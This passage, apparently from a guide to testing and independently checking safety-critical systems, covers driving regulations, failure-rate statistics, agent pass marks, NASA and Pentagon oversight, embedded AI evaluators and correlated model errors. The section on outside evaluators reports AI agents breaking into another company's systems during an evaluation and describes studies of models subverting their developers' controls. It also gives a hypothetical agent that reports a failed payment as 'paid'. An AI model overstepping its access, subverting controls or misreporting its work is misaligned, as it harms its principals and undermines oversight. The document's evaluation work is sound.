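UN Regulation 157 contains something closer to a pass mark. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and it has been in force since January 2021, with 57 parties listed by the United Nations. The regulation requires the system to avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if three conditions hold, according to the text on Lexploria, a legal database. The other car must keep a steady, lower speed. Its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. And the time to collision when it enters the lane must exceed

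*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second and 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared. The first term is the distance the car loses to the other while it brakes away the difference, *v*²/(2 × 6), divided by the closing speed *v*. The 0.35 seconds are an allowance for delay.

In the concrete scenario above, the speed difference is 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, so the limit is about 1.04 seconds. A gap of 25 metres leaves the car 3 seconds, so it has to avoid the collision. With a gap of only 8 metres, it has 0.96 seconds, which is below the limit, so the formula no longer applies. The system then has to do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

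*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, explains that the regulation offers two mathematical models of that driver for separating preventable motorway conflicts from unpreventable ones. When researchers applied such models to near-crashes that human drivers had escaped, one model crashed in three of them, while the other generally braked much earlier than the people had. The same car behaviour could therefore pass against one model and fail against the other.

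According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), one carmaker derived logical scenarios for its lane-keeping system from the UN regulation.

The newest international rules, which the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026, cover automated driving systems in general and drop most fixed pass marks. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must maintain audited safety management, show that their test environments are credible, demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it in service. A session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) states that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The benchmark is still a competent and careful human driver, but the manufacturer must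 make the case that its system meets it.

The rules exist in two versions because the countries belong to two treaties. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which decide whether and how to put it into national law. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, UN Regulation 185 will bind countries that approve vehicles before sale, including Japan and the members of the European Union.

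Regulation 185 is not yet in force and can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News, however, expected the new rules to take effect in about a month. In September 2026 officials were still due to revise the guidance on how to interpret both texts.

### What 300 clean runs show

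Regulators have moved away from fixed marks partly because a test can support only a limited claim. The simplest claim comes from a test with no failures. If a system fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For 300 runs,

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099.

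A system that fails 1% of the time or more has less than a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Testers therefore say that 300 clean runs support a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For *n* clean runs, the upper limit at that confidence is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean runs support a rate below about 0.1%.

A strict pass mark also rejects some good systems. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs, a tenth of the rate the claim allows, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300. If the testers instead plan 473 runs and allow one failure, they can make the same claim of a failure rate below 1%, and the good system passes about 92% of the time. They have to choose the number of runs beforehand, because the calculation no longer holds if they start with 300, see a failure and then add runs until the total looks acceptable.

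Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A system with a true failure rate of 1% completes 300 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. If its developers make small changes after each failed test and the changes have no effect, they still have about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. Developers should fix the faults that a failure reveals, but the next acceptance test then needs new cases.

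As with the cut-ins, the 1% figure applies only to the mix of cases tested, so the company should draw its 300 documents at random from the post it receives.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take around 8.8 billion miles.

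Kalra and Paddock calculate that far fewer miles are needed for less severe events, because those events are more common. Showing that a system matches the human rate of reported injuries takes about 3.9 million miles without one. Injuries are therefore a more practical measure, though a system could cause few minor injuries and still make a rare, deadly mistake. By December 2025, Waymo had reported more than 100 million miles in its driverless taxis. Even if there had been no deaths in 100 million miles, that would show only that the death rate was below about 3 per 100 million miles, which is nearly three times the human rate.

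Menzel and colleagues give this as the reason for testing by scenario. A rig can run a million close cut-ins without waiting for them to happen on the road. But the results are little help in estimating deaths per mile unless engineers know how often each scenario occurs on real roads and how far to trust the simulation, and for rare situations they usually know neither.

### Rates that no test can demonstrate

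Aircraft makers face a much harder target, because regulators want catastrophic failures of a system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one test rig or 342 years for a thousand.

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing can't close this gap. In one, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined the obvious ways around it. Engineers can extrapolate from how failures become rarer as they fix faults, but Butler and Finelli found that reaching such low rates this way also takes an infeasible amount of testing. Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are unrelated, two will almost never fail together. But the teams may misunderstand the same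 requirement. To show that the failures are unrelated at the level needed, testers would have to observe joint failures, which are as rare as failures of the whole system.

Littlewood and Strigini showed that someone who starts with no particular opinion about a program, and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. By the same reasoning, the chance of a billion more failure-free hours is about one in a million. Other evidence, such as a record with similar systems, careful development or mathematical proof, can raise the estimate. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could combine such evidence into justified confidence at the level aviation requires.

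Both papers are about what anyone can know before accepting software, and neither claims that such reliable software doesn't exist. Some airliner software has built up a very good record over many millions of flight hours, but only in service, after it was accepted. The argument has less force where a failure costs money and somebody can reverse it, because a failure rate of one in 10,000 may then be good enough, and 30,000 runs are practical.

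### San Francisco, December 2025

This arithmetic assumes that one run's failure doesn't make another's more likely. A power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025 showed how badly that assumption can fail. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. A little after 7 p.m. a company spokesperson announced that Waymo had suspended its service, according to Mission Local (2025). The cars were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon.

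Waymo had prepared for traffic lights without power. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. That Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. So many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited for a response in streets that were already jammed.

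Waymo published no figures for the requests or the delays, but an invented example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose four remote staff each take 30 seconds per request, so they answer eight a minute. On an ordinary day two requests arrive each minute, and cars rarely wait. If a power cut raises that to 12 a minute, the backlog grows by four a minute. After half an hour 120 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes. This happens even though every car behaves as designed and the staff work at full speed.

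A test of one car at one dark junction would have passed, and so would 300 such tests run one after another. The scenario was on Waymo's list, and its procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, but the number of cars that needed help at once went beyond the expected range. A logical scenario should include a range for that number, just as it does for the gap in a cut-in.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, so it is unclear how much the networks contributed. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-assistance software treats each car separately.

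Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars when a region has lost power, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars then ask for confirmation less often, which shortens the queue. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, so it needs evidence that the cars cross safely without asking, as well as a test with hundreds of simulated cars and a realistic number of staff.

### Three scenarios for the invoice system

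The invoice system's thread runs from the arrival of a document to payment into the merchant's bank account. If the company has added the merchant's own invoice number to the reader agent's record, as the analysis of unsafe commands suggested, it could write these acceptance tests.

| Scenario | Correct outcome | Required path | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | The merchant gets the exact sum once, by the due date | Approval comes before payment, and the account matches the supplier list | 300 runs with no wrong payment, no breach of the path and at most 6 needless questions to a person |
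| Reminder for a paid invoice | No second payment | The payment agent compares the merchant's invoice number with paid debts before it decides | 300 runs with no second payment and no skipped comparison |
| Month-end rush: 500 documents in an hour, while the bank replies slowly | The system pays every due invoice once and on time | No payment without approval, and at most 40 questions an hour to the clerk | 59 rushes with no breach of either column |

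The ordinary invoice has two pass marks because some failures do more harm than others. A wrong payment loses money, so the mark for wrong payments allows none. A needless question takes a clerk a minute, and a system that never asked would probably miss something, so the mark for needless questions allows some. Six questions in 300 runs is 2%, and that result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%.

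The reminder scenario shows why the path needs its own pass mark. Suppose the testers leave only €5,000 in the budget after paying an €8,000 invoice. The approver agent refuses the reminder because it exceeds the budget, so no second payment goes out in any of the 300 runs. But the traces might show that the approver forwarded each refused record, and that in 12 runs the payment agent declined it without comparing the invoice numbers. With a larger budget, those 12 runs could have ended in double payments. A skipped check is more common than the loss it can lead to, so 300 runs are enough to find it. In Kalra and Paddock's study, injuries are easier to count than deaths for the same reason. The testers should also run the scenario with enough money left in the budget for a second payment.

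Like the trace-based tests, the pass mark allows harmless differences in order and requires only that the comparison happen before the decision. If a reminder has no invoice number, the correct response is to ask a person, and the testers should include such reminders in the same proportion as the company receives them.

In the month-end rush, each batch counts as one run because its 500 documents share the same slow bank and the same clerk. Fifty-nine clean batches contain 29,500 documents but support only the claim that fewer than 5% of rushes fail, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. For a company with 12 month-ends a year, a 5% failure rate would mean one failed rush about every 20 months. The limit on questions is based on the clerk's capacity, about 40 answers an hour. Without that limit, a system could pass by referring all 500 documents to a person.

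A system that passes the reminder test could still cause substantial losses. Perhaps 50 of the 1,000 documents a month are reminders, so a failure rate just under 1% would allow a double payment about every two months. To show that double payments happen less than once in ten years, or once in 6,000 reminders, the company would need about 18,000 clean runs. It would do better to add a few lines of ordinary code that check each payment before it reaches the bank's tool and refuse any whose merchant and invoice number match an earlier one. Engineers can read and test that code thoroughly. The agents' judgement then matters only for reminders without a number, and the company can use its test runs on those.

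### How agent evaluations set pass marks

No general standard sets the pass marks a company should use. In July 2026 guidance, Singapore AISI suggests two approaches. Evaluators can list failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, and have developers fix and retest until these are gone. Where an absolute mark is hard to define, they can compare the system with an earlier version, with people doing the same job, or with similar systems.

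The invoice system's double payment belongs on the list of unacceptable failures. But "none seen" means little without a number of runs beside it, and "retest until resolved" invites the repeated attempts described above. A comparison with people avoids an arbitrary figure, as the UN's careful driver does. The company would first have to measure its clerks, and if they pay one reminder in 200 twice, it needs about 600 clean runs to show that the agents do no worse. An average also hides the difference between a clerk who makes one mistake and three agents on the same model that make it 50 times in an afternoon. (How to compare two versions of a system is a subject for the section on changes.)

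Under the guidance, evaluators should judge both the outcome and the path. For an agent with a fixed workflow, they can check the exact sequence of tool calls. For an agent that chooses its own route, they should check milestones and the final state, such as whether a file has the right contents, because the agent may reach the goal by a different path. Evaluators should also compare what an agent reports with what it did. A payment agent that reports "paid" after the bank has rejected the transfer has failed, even if a clerk later sends the money.

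Some benchmarks score agents on repeated attempts. τ-bench, the customer-service test that the simulated-user studies used, has a measure called pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. When τ-bench came out in 2024, the best agent succeeded in all eight attempts on less than a quarter of the shop tasks. Those models are long out of date, but the measure is still useful because it can distinguish agents with the same average success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so it succeeds in all eight attempts at a task only 43% of the time. The second always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so its score for eight attempts is still 90%. A company can give the tenth task to a person, but it can't tell in advance when the first agent will fail.

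Eight passes in eight runs of a single case support only the claim that the agent's failure rate on that case is below about 31%. Benchmarks that run each case eight times can therefore rank agents, but they can't establish the low failure rates a payment system needs.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* recommends narrowing the claim. Evidence may not support "the agents handle invoices correctly", but it could support a claim about euro invoices under €20,000 from merchants on the supplier list, handled by these versions of the three agents. The claim should state how much results vary between runs, and software should block any job outside its limits. The claim also needs an expiry date and a named person to decide what happens then, because the paper treats putting such a system into service as a decision its owners have to keep making. The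 UN's driving rules similarly require manufacturers to report critical events promptly and safety data every year.

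## Having independent people check the system

The person who decides whether the invoice system can keep paying bills may be under pressure to approve it, having promised the board that it would save money. Also, someone who forgot about payment reminders when writing the specification will probably forget them again when writing the tests. High-stakes projects therefore add independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which people other than the developers check the system. For a finished system, as opposed to a simulation, validation means comparing it with what its users need.

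### Three kinds of independence

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call independence the most misunderstood feature of IV&V. They describe it as freedom to work without interference and divide it into the same three kinds as IEEE 1012, the verification and validation standard from the engineering society IEEE.

Technical independence means that the checkers had no part in building the system and work out for themselves what it has to do. They use their own tools where they can. If they have to share an expensive simulation with the developers, they first test it for errors that could hide errors in the product. In the invoice system, a checker who starts from the merchant's letters might find the double payment, but one who starts from the reader agent's records won't, because that checker has already accepted that each document is a separate record.

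Managerial independence means the checkers answer to an organisation other than the one building the system. They choose what to examine and how, and they report their findings without needing the developers' approval. Otherwise a project manager who is behind schedule can steer them towards the parts that work.

Financial independence means that somebody outside the development team controls the checkers' budget. If a development manager controlled it, they could prevent an unwelcome finding without forbidding the test, by letting the money run out first.

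A project can have one kind of independence without the others. An outside expert whom the developers hire, pay and direct has only technical independence. The 2004 edition of the standard (IEEE, 2005) describes several forms of IV&V, from "classical", which has all three kinds, to "embedded", in which the developer's own staff do the checking and have little independence of any kind. AI companies use "embedded" differently, for outsiders who work on their premises.

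### NASA's software checkers

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because a seal in a booster rocket failed, and all seven crew members died. Software did not cause the accident, but the presidential commission that investigated it found NASA's internal safety checks too weak. NASA traces its independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme to that commission and the National Research Council.

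NASA did not set up the programme until 1993. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, was still urging independent oversight of the shuttle's software. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) judged the existing checks generally good but found gaps in how they covered requirements, interactions between subsystems, new hardware and software platforms, and abnormal conditions. Most of the spacecraft losses described earlier involved at least one of these areas.

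The programme has its own site in Fairmont, West Virginia. It can't check everything, so NASA's chief engineer selects projects each year by how likely their software is to fail and how bad the consequences would be, according to *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*, an audit summary by the agency's inspector general. Within a project, the analysts rank the software's capabilities by risk and check the riskiest first. This leaves some software out, and it is doubtful whether the Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software had any IV&V.

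The analysts read requirements, designs, code and test results to check whether the software will do what it should, avoid doing what it should not, and respond properly when something goes wrong. For the Mars Polar Lander, an analyst making the second check would have listed the events that could shut down the engines too early, then looked for the line of code that prevents each one from doing so. There was no such line for the unfolding of the legs.

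Bill Jackson, then the centre's acting director, told SpaceNews that in six years its engineers had caught 248 software flaws that could have destroyed a mission, or about 41 a year. NASA was not losing 41 missions a year before the programme existed, so without it the developers would have caught many of these flaws later, or the conditions that trigger them would never have arisen. Jackson was also describing his own centre's work. A comparison of similar projects with and without IV&V would be better evidence, but NASA is unlikely to leave a risky project unchecked to get it.

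Without that evidence, a manager can still work out how much the checking has to achieve. IV&V that costs $5 million on a $500 million mission pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the mission by one percentage point, but the manager has to judge whether it does.

### The Pentagon's testing office

DOT&E, the office that reported the F-35 simulation's delays, checks weapons more than software. The US armed services run their own operational tests, and DOT&E oversees them and judges the results. The tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specification, as POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, points out in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

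Congress created the office in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The director reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress, which gives the office strong managerial independence. It has much less financial independence, because the secretary can cut its staff and budget.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office on 27 May 2025. His memo said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. According to Military Times (2025), the office had 94 staff and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth also ended its contractor support and expected to save more than $300 million a year, MeriTalk reports.

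A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff told the auditors they had received more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields. When work on a support contract stopped, they had trouble accessing test data for about two months.

According to GAO's full report, as cited in a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the cuts reduced authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The list of programmes under oversight shrank by only about a third, from 265 to 173, so the number of programmes per post rose from about 2.1 to 5.8.

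On 30 July 2026 the office also withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine the details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, replied that the law requires an unclassified version and that the reports put pressure on the Pentagon to fix defects. The Pentagon's worry has some basis, since AI has made it easier to combine scattered facts. But outsiders learned from these reports that the Pentagon had bought hundreds of F-35s before it finished testing them.

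### Cost, delay and late access

Hegseth makes the usual argument against independent checkers, that they duplicate the developers' work and delay something people need. Former officials told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, because the services still test their weapons. Others told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*) that weapons might reach the troops faster, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

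It matters a lot whether the checkers cause the delay or only reveal it. The F-35 trials were delayed because the simulation wasn't ready, and having fewer testers would not have made it ready sooner.

Testers cause delay when they arrive late, because every fault they find then means reopening finished work. A manager who brings them in at the end will conclude from experience that testing slows projects down. According to the Warren letter, GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's policies for most of its weapons spending largely left out involving testers early.

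A checker who suggests a design early in a project may be reluctant to condemn it later. Checkers can limit this problem by reading and criticising requirements from the start while leaving the solutions to the developers. The National Academies recommend wider IV&V when software changes are large and deadlines are critical, but warn that the same deadlines, combined with tight budgets, can push managers to reduce it.

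### Outside evaluators in AI laboratories

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models shortly before release, which is also late. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught problems like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The danger arose while OpenAI was using its models internally, and it also depended on how OpenAI contained and monitored them, which a test of the finished model doesn't cover. Apollo wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument.

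In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to letting evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, including "employee-like access". On 29 September both companies and four others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent external auditors or evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, what access they would have and who they would report to.

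Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would get closer access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

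OpenAI followed on 16 November with pilots for four organisations. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour. Goodfire examines the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to consulting than to independent checking.

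Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and explain what it could not examine, but it can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

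Formal access is less useful if employees are afraid to use it. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

California legislators have proposed setting some of these terms by law. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, restrict their conflicts of interest and let the public report auditors' misconduct. The table compares these proposals, the accord and three of the evaluators on the three kinds of independence.

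| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Own methods and wide access, but not to model design | Publishes without approval, subject to redactions; Anthropic chose it | Nonprofit that raises its own money |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Outside specialists, with access still developing | More limited publication rights than METR | Anthropic pays, and the two run a joint business group |
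| Apollo at OpenAI | Own experiments on four agreed questions | Publishes its limits; needs OpenAI's confirmation to use most interviews | OpenAI decides whether a second pilot follows |
| White House accord | Access left open | Companies choose their own evaluators | Funding left open |
| SB 813 (2025 form) | Private bodies assess the systems | The state designates the bodies | Bodies may compete for developers' business |
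| AB 1405 (2025 form) | No test method | The state registers auditors and receives complaints | Restricts conflicts of interest |

Several of them are weakest on financial independence. In an open letter mentioned by Tom's Guide, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess, which would exclude Accenture. Nonprofits can meet that condition if donors support them, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. SB 813 carries a different risk. If developers can choose their certifier, a lenient one may attract the most customers unless the state removes it.

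The 2025 memo cut most of DOT&E's civilian posts but left its right to report to Congress intact, so a law alone does not secure an evaluator's budget. An AI evaluator with only a voluntary agreement is in an even weaker position.

### Who would check the invoice system

All these evaluators work with companies that make models. The invoice company buys finished agents from three suppliers, who may build on other companies' models and frameworks (the software that runs the agent's loop). Each party sees a different part of the system.

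| Party | What it sees | What it would need to find the double payment |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model's behaviour in its own tests | The agents' instructions and tools |
| Framework maker | Whether messages and tool calls get through | The meaning of a record |
| Agent supplier | Its own agent's instructions and traces | The other two suppliers' instructions |
| The company | Invoices, records and bank statements | Somebody who compares them |

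OpenAI itself advises that an agent's performance also depends on the software around the model, so a clean report on the model is only a component test, however independent its author was. Only the company holds both the first input and the final effect, so it has to commission the check itself. (Whether it can also bring all the parts together for a test is a question for the section on assumptions.)

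The company could ask an outside accountant to compare 60 of the month's 1,000 payments with the original invoices and the bank statement. To be independent in all three ways, the accountant would draw the sample without using the agents' records, report to the board instead of the project's manager, and be paid from a budget the manager doesn't control. If ten payments are wrong each month, the sample has about a 46% chance of including at least one, rising to 84% over three months. The company's contracts should also let the accountant see each supplier's instructions and traces, because without them the accountant could find a double payment but not be able to explain it.

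### When one model checks another

The accountant might take five hours to check sixty payments, while a fourth agent could check all 1,000 in minutes. Using a checker whose model comes from a different company doesn't guarantee an independent check, though. Software engineers learned from human programmers that two parties can work separately and still make the same mistakes.

Experimental evidence supported Butler and Finelli's objection to majority voting, that separate teams may share a misunderstanding. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200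 tests to be accepted.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two inputs eight did. That is many times more joint failures than independent programs would produce, and the researchers rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently at the 99% confidence level.

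Several students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but can give the wrong answer in a computer with limited precision. Some inputs were harder than others, so even different mistakes tended to cause failures on the same inputs. Supporters of the method objected that students working on a small problem were a poor model of industrial teams. Later analyses of the data found that a majority vote among three programs was more reliable on average than a single program, though the gain was smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

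Language models have more in common than those students did, since their makers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often pairs of models chose the same answer when both were wrong. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, but many pairs agreed far more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so a more accurate checker can make fewer errors but be more likely to give the same wrong answer as the model it checks when both are wrong.

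The benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which model that was. These figures don't transfer directly to invoices, because exam questions with tempting wrong options may encourage more shared errors.

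A checking agent usually sees the first agent's answer before it decides, and may adopt its mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a model adopts a wrong answer more readily when it resembles the model's own errors. The rate of errors that get through is the first agent's error rate multiplied by the checker's average chance of accepting those errors. Suppose the reader agent gets 5% of records wrong, and the checker accepts 10% of random errors but 60% of the ones it would have made itself. Then 0.5% of all records end up wrong if the reader's errors are random, and 3% if they match the checker's.

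The company gets a better check if the checker uses different evidence. A fourth agent adds little if it only reads the first agent's record and confirms that it looks right. If it instead reads the original document without seeing that record, and ordinary code compares the two results, the first agent's answer can't influence it. Both agents may still misread the same bad scan, but the bank statement and the accountant provide checks that don't depend on a similar model reading it.

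Before relying on the checker, the company can measure it by fault injection. It should plant mistakes the reader agent has actually made, such as recording reminders as new debts, because random errors would make the checker look better than it is. If the checker catches 95 of 100 random errors but only 40 of 100 real ones, the company should expect it to catch about 40% of real mistakes and keep the accountant.

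## Deciding what to test again after a change

The accountant's check of sixty payments applies only to the versions of the agents that made those payments. If a supplier updates its agent, the company has to decide which tests to repeat, because repeating all of them after every change would cost too much. Engineers face the same decision when they reuse a proven part in a new product. Before Ariane 5's first flight, they made the wrong decision about which tests to repeat for a part that had worked well on an earlier rocket.

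### Ariane 5, 1996

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), guidance software that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4 caused the failure.

The software ran in a unit that measures the rocket's movements and orientation. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. It still ran for about 40 seconds of flight because, on Ariane 4, this had let engineers restart an interrupted countdown without realigning the unit, which took 45 minutes or more. They had needed this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the function to run after lift-off, but the engineers left it unchanged, presumably because they did not want to alter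 software that worked.

The function calculated a value that grew with the rocket's horizontal speed, then converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large and the conversion failed. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults and a backup can take over. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

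Engineers could have found the error at several stages. They analysed the software and identified seven variables that might cause such a failure. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those three values were physically limited or had a large margin. This was wrong for the horizontal value, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three against flight path data. The project's documents recorded the reasoning where outside reviewers were unlikely to find it.

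The supplier tested the unit thoroughly but never with Ariane 5's flight path, because the project's partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification. Testing the unit on a turntable with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the error.

Engineers also simulated complete flights with much of the real equipment connected, but used software models in place of the two guidance units. They had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, arguing that the units had already passed their own tests, that the test signals would be too imprecise to judge the rocket's navigation, and that only a model could simulate the units' failures. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought a less precise simulation with the real units would have been better because these tests were supposed to check the whole system. When investigators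 later ran the unit's software on the actual flight path, it failed the same way it had in flight.

### Tracing what a change affects

Aviation and car engineers usually choose which tests to repeat through change-impact analysis. They start with the changed item, trace everything that depends on it, retest those parts, and record why they are not retesting the rest.

Suppose the maker of the braking car's radar releases new software that sends a distance every 100 milliseconds instead of every 50. At 20 metres per second, the car now travels two metres between readings instead of one, so engineers have to repeat the braking scenarios. The trace also leads to the controller's fault detection, although nobody changed it. If the controller reports a radar fault after 150 milliseconds without a message, a single lost message is now enough to trigger the report, when it used to take three in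 a row. Engineers therefore repeat the fault-injection tests too. They can skip the electrical tests of the brake valve, because the controller still sends it the same range of currents.

The written reason for skipping a test matters as much as the trace. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) concludes from the lander's unrepeated leg test that engineers should rerun tests after any correction or revision unless they have a clear reason not to. Ariane's engineers had a reason for leaving the value unprotected, but it was false. The inquiry board recommended that projects give such justifications the same attention as code.

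The analysis also has to cover changes in a part's surroundings. ISO 26262 requires an impact analysis when a car maker uses an unchanged system in a different environment. DO-178C has manufacturers reassess safety when they move software to another aircraft. Tracing the effects of Ariane 5's new flight path would have led to the horizontal speed and then to the conversion. This would have been hard to do from the unit's specification, because the flight path wasn't in it.

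### Changes that nobody declares

An impact analysis begins when somebody reports a change, but an agent system can change without a report, most obviously when a provider changes a model and keeps the same name.

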